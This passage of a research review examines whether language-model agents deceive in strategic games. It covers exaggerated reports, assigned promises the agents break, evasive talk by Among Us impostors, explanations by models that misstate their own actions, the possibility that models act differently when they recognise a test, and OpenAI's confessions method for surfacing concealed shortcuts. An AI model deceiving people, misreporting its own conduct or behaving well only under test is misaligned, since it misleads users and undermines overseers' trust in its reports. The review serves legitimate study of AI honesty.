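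How much a speaker should explore is also unsettled. In these simulations, reducing randomness very slowly nearly always led to full honesty when interests were the same, but lowered the speaker's payoff when they differed. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can't choose the best rate for both. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) argues for exploration in a game where players can send a free signal of cooperation before deciding whether to help each other. One strategy in this game is to send the signal and never help.

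*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, from October 2026, still predicts that agents with partly conflicting rewards will end up with coarse messages, as Condorelli and Furlan's did. Calvano and colleagues' speaker reveals more. Their listener adjusts at once, while Condorelli and Furlan's had to learn alongside the speaker. But the studies also differ in the number of states and the details of exploration, so the cause of the disagreement is not yet clear. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a listener who learns more slowly than the speaker would do worse, and that the messages might then lose all meaning. They have not tested this, and they plan experiments to see whether people can follow an algorithm whose language keeps changing. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models, which start out knowing a human language,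 mostly state the true number plus their bias in the same game.

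## Language-model agents when lying would pay

When a language model learns that the state is 0.50 and reports 0.62, its report is false. Whether the report is also insincere depends on what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer the belief from other evidence, and the evidence they choose affects which reports they count as insincere.

### What counts as a model's belief

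Suppose a language model plays the adviser in the advice game. It reads an inspection report that rates the product Bad, then tells the listener that the product is "good".

The simplest approach is to treat the information in the prompt as the model's belief, which makes the statement insincere. But the model may have misread the report. To check, a researcher can ask the same model about the same product when nothing depends on the answer. If it calls the product Good there too, the false statement was probably a mistake. (This test can also clear a model too easily, since one that praises every product out of habit would give the same answer both times.)

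Another approach is to look at behaviour. Ward and colleagues, whose definition of the incentive to deceive appeared earlier, used this approach to define deception itself in a 2023 paper. By their definition, a speaker deceives a listener if he intentionally causes her to believe a claim that is false and that he does not believe himself. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that another action would suit it just as well if the effect were guaranteed.

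A researcher could apply this to the adviser by giving it a budget and letting it choose products for itself. If it buys products that it has observed to be Good but refuses this one, it acts as though this one is Bad. If it also wouldn't praise the product to a listener who was already convinced, then it gave the praise to change the listener's belief. But in many experiments the model only decides what to say, so there is no separate behaviour to compare with its words.

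Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity whether the product is Good or Bad. If the probe indicates "Bad" while the model writes "good", that suggests a lie. However, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) point out in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that a probe can find information the model doesn't use in producing its output. A better test is to alter the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. They did this with two small models in a repeated game. When they removed one component from a late layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model changed its action between rounds 70% of the time instead of 6%. That component distinguished cooperative messages from self-interested ones, so the result doesn't reveal a belief about any fact, but researchers could test a supposed belief in the same way.

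### False numbers that reveal the truth

The first approach is reasonably safe when the prompt states the relevant fact in plain numbers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used such a prompt when they gave a version of Crawford and Sobel's game to eight language models. Each model read the true state, a number from 0 to 1, and both sides' payoffs, then sent one short message. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B.

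The researchers used 200 states at each of five biases from 0 to 0.12. With later additions, they collected 39,569 messages, 12,000 of them under a plan they had registered in advance. The pooled results leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Informativeness here is mutual information, rescaled so that 0 means the message reveals nothing and 1 means it reveals everything:

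| Bias | Informativeness in the best equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages | Speaker's average loss in the best equilibrium | Speaker's typical loss with the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less when the bias was larger, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Part of the decline may come from the top of the scale. With a bias of 0.12, a model that never reports a number above 1 gives the same report for every state above 0.88.

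The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, and they did not use intervals. When the bias was zero, every model reported the state exactly, so the false numbers at higher biases were not copying errors. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A third of the prompts stressed accurate and honest communication, so the models must have added the bias to nearly all of those reports too.

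A report like this is false if the number is a claim about the state. It still reveals the state to a listener who knows the habit, because she can subtract the bias, as with the referee's inflated marks. The exaggeration therefore gains the model nothing here. Suppose the state is 0.50, the bias is 0.12 and the model reports 0.62. The listener has learned that a report of 0.62 means the state is 0.50, so she chooses 0.50. The model's payoff would be highest if she chose 0.62, so it loses 0.12², or 0.0144, the same amount it would have lost by reporting honestly.

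The models may not have been making claims about the state. Most messages were bare numbers, and "0.62" could also mean "please choose 0.62", in which case the speaker was truthfully stating what it wanted. A prompt that required a full sentence, such as "the state is 0.62", would have removed the ambiguity.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, depending on the bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning practically never did.

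A model could produce these intervals without understanding why they are right, since the formula is standard and probably in its training data. As a check, the researchers asked for two more intervals than the correct number, which no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9–35% of its messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium instead. GPT-5.5 did this at most 2% of the time and otherwise mostly complied, using labels such as "Interval 9". This is some evidence that Gemini worked out the equilibrium, but GPT-5.5 may have been fitting intervals to whatever number it received.

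Using the intervals made the speaker worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This happened because the listener was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to the messages afterwards. It learned whatever code a model used, so neither vagueness nor exaggeration could mislead it. A speaker facing such a listener does better by revealing everything than by being vague.

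Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can communicate strategically but have no tendency to do so. This seems right about intervals, but the models' exaggerated reports also fit a simple attempt to mislead a trusting listener. A speaker who expects the listener to take his number literally does best by adding exactly his bias, as some of Cai and Wang's students did. One could test this by telling the model that the listener always subtracts the bias. A model trying to mislead her would then add twice the bias.

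The first analysis of the interval messages was badly wrong. The listener program took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line through all of them, so it treated the 7 in "Interval 7" and the 0.51 in "between 0.51 and 0.74" as values on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program scored its informativeness at 0.17. After the researchers wrote separate rules for each type of message, the score rose to 0.54, about the equilibrium value. A formula for counting intervals was also faulty and could never return more than two. The researchers found the errors by reading the messages, and they now recommend the same check for any study in which a fitted program interprets a model's messages.

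The study is a preprint. Each model sent only one message per game, so no listener could respond and no speaker had a reputation to protect. Vagueness could never have benefited the speaker, so the experiment also does not show what these models would do if it did.

### Broken promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would keep to their announcements in six games with groups of three to five players. Each model read the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then chose an action privately. The prompts told it to maximise its payout. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and the rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

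These figures need a benchmark. Shi and colleagues paired every possible announcement by the model with every situation the other players' announcements could create. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore match it by chance in half of the cases with two possible actions and one sixth of those with six. It would break 50% of its promises in three of the games and 83% in the others, or 66.7% overall. The table compares this with three models in groups of three:

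| Game | A player's payoff | Promises broken if the model ignores its announcement | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Diner's dilemma | Enjoyment of 5 from a dish costing 2, or 10 from a dish costing 8, minus an equal share of the bill | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
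| El Farol bar | 0 for staying at home; 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Fishing | Own catch of 0–5 fish, or 0 if the total exceeds three per player | 83% | 83% | 52% | 42% |
| Public goods | Tokens kept out of 5, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool | 83% | 83% | 42% | 0% |
| Weakest link | 3 × the group's lowest effort − 2 × own effort, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 3% |

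GPT-5-mini's rates exactly match those of a player unaffected by the announcement. The average across models, 56.6%, is only 10 points below the benchmark, so announcements had only a little influence. Other models varied more from game to game. In the bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B always did the opposite of what they had announced, even though this made them worse off in half of the cases.

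Shi and colleagues count every departure from an announced action as a lie, including some that help everyone. In one example, a fisherman has announced a catch of two fish and the two others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If he catches one fish instead, the lake survives and he gets one fish rather than none. The models took such opportunities to benefit themselves without harming the group 72.9% of the time on average. When they could gain only at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time.

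The difference suggests that the models gave some weight to other players, but it also depends on which opportunities each game offered. The public goods game gives clearer evidence because every broken promise that benefits the player harms the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their promises in it, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its own. This may not show loyalty, because Qwen3-30B also kept promises in the weakest-link game when breaking them would have benefited it without harming anyone. It may just have been slower to spot a better action.

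A more serious limitation is that the researchers assigned promises to the models instead of letting them make their own. They did this so that every model would face the same choices. The researchers argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But people feel less bound by a promise that someone else made in their name, and models may also treat the two cases differently. The study therefore measures whether models follow an announcement attributed to them, not whether they promise insincerely.

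Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to rate how far the models' explanations showed awareness that they were breaking a promise. In about half of 20,428 cases, the explanation never mentioned the announcement. This share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers take this as a sign that models mostly pursue payoffs without reflecting on the promise. However, the prompt asked for only a brief explanation, so a model may have left out something it had considered.

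The explanations are not always reliable about what they do mention, either. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of zero to encourage the others to catch more, but the researchers had chosen that announcement. In another, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch nothing, but its recorded action was to catch five.

### Messages that make agents steadier

In two related studies, the models wrote their own messages. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In some games, each agent could send one sentence before every round. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, all small models with 7–9 billion parameters. The researchers described the game in six ways, for example as a business matter or as a team activity. With messages,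 the average cooperation rate followed a significantly smoother path from round to round in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description.

The average cooperation rate can stay constant while every agent keeps switching actions, for example if half of the agents cooperate only in odd rounds and the rest only in even rounds. The later study by Lorè and colleagues therefore counted how often each agent changed its action. It covered four games with the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) in different orders. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

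Agents changed their action in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen changed its action 94% of the time without messages, and many of its pairs switched together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this pattern earns each agent an average of 2 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Messages also increased cooperation and raised payoffs by 0.4–1.0 per round, depending on the game. However, messages made agents less steady in five combinations of model, game and description, all involving a social or team setting.

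In theory, non-binding messages need not have any effect, so these changes are large. But the measures do not show whether the messages were sincere, because an agent that promises to cooperate and defects every time counts as perfectly steady.

It isn't clear how much the agents responded to what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, much as Lowe and colleagues replaced messages with random symbols. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points and unrelated text reduced it by 7. For Falcon, the reductions were 4.4 and 4.8 points, so the content of the latest message seems to have made no difference. The unrelated text made all four models less steady when the prompt presented it as the partner's message.

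In all four models, the effect of a cooperative or self-interested message depended on what the partner had done in the previous round. A listener needs to compare words with actions in this way to judge sincerity, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models were estimating how far to trust the partner.

### A game whose rules invite lying

In the party game *Among Us*, some players are secretly impostors, who win by killing the other players, the crewmates, without being caught. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight agents, all using the language model Llama 3.2. Denying a killing is part of the impostor's assigned role, and the other players know that someone is likely to lie. The game is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would mislead somebody who expects the truth, but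 it can show how a model deceives others when it has a clear motive.

The impostors rarely told outright lies. The researchers used the language model Gemini to classify statements, and of those it labelled as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were false. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages false statements but leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. A simpler explanation is that the impostors hardly asserted anything. About 98% of what they said was proposals and instructions (such as a suggestion to check a certain room), which cannot be true or false.

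The classification is also uncertain. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but it also labelled some crewmates' statements evasive, although crewmates have much less to hide. Some of what it counted as deception may therefore be ordinary vagueness from a fairly weak model.

Deception did not help the impostors win. The mix of false, evasive and incomplete statements hardly differed between games they won and lost. Evasive statements were more common in games where the players voted more people out, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more votes also have more meetings, so the agents had more chances to make every kind of statement.

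### Why the results differ

Combining these experiments into a single rate of lying would be a mistake, because a model could do badly on one measure and well on another. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much a message revealed about a known fact, Shi and colleagues counted departures from an assigned promise, and Milkowski and Weninger counted evasive talk in a game about deceiving people.

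Differences in the prompts probably matter too, although the evidence is uneven. In the game with numbers, stressing honesty rather than the speaker's own payoff made almost no difference. But every version of the prompt stated the payoff rule and the bias, so a model always had a number it could add to the true one. Shi and colleagues told all their models to maximise their payout, so their results can't show how many promises the models would have kept without that instruction. The prompt had a clearer effect in the study by Bhandary and colleagues described earlier, where agents given permission to lie departed from their announcements more often.

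More reasoning helped models find strategic messages when they had a hint, but without one, the reasoning models exaggerated in the same way as the others. Promise-keeping did not improve or worsen steadily with ability either. GPT-5-nano broke 55.5% of its promises, GPT-5-mini 66.7% and GPT-5 63.9%. The studies of *Among Us* and of steadiness tested only small or older models, so their findings may not apply to the strongest models now in use.

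None of the studies tested whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the prompts make recognition easy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' neutral prompt tells the model it is the sender in a communication game, and Shi and colleagues' prompt describes it as an agent in a strategic game. A model might treat lying in a game as a fair move and still be honest with a customer, or it might behave well only because it recognises a test. Lorè and colleagues left out the usual names of their games, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer, but the situation is still obviously artificial because the prompt includes a payoff table.

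### Rewarding an honest account separately

In these experiments, the researchers took the model's training as given. A developer can also change how training rewards honesty. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls *confessions*. After giving its ordinary answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

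Without the separation, a model that honestly admitted misconduct would lose the reward for it. A judge who rarely caught concealed cheating would then have to impose a very large penalty to make honesty worthwhile, as with fines for lying.

With confessions, the model keeps the reward for its answer whatever it admits, and gets another if the judge considers its second report honest. Admission therefore earns more than concealment if it convinces the judge more often, which it should be able to do because the judge then knows where to look. In terms of the advice game, the developer still pays a commission for the answer, but not for lying about it afterwards.

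OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way. When the model had lied or taken shortcuts in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Further training made the confessions modestly more honest.

The method does not itself discourage misconduct, because the model keeps whatever it gained from it. It also reveals only the faults the model has noticed. A model that has misunderstood an instruction may sincerely report having followed it, so a confession that reports no faults is weaker evidence of good work than an admission is of bad work. The judge also has to reject false admissions, or a model could earn the reward by confessing to faults it did not commit.

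Honest confessions may be harder to encourage after training. During training, the developer can keep the confession out of the reward for the answer. But a confession is useful only if somebody acts on it, and if a company uses confessions to discard answers or to decide which models to retrain, a model that prefers to avoid those outcomes again has something to lose by being honest.
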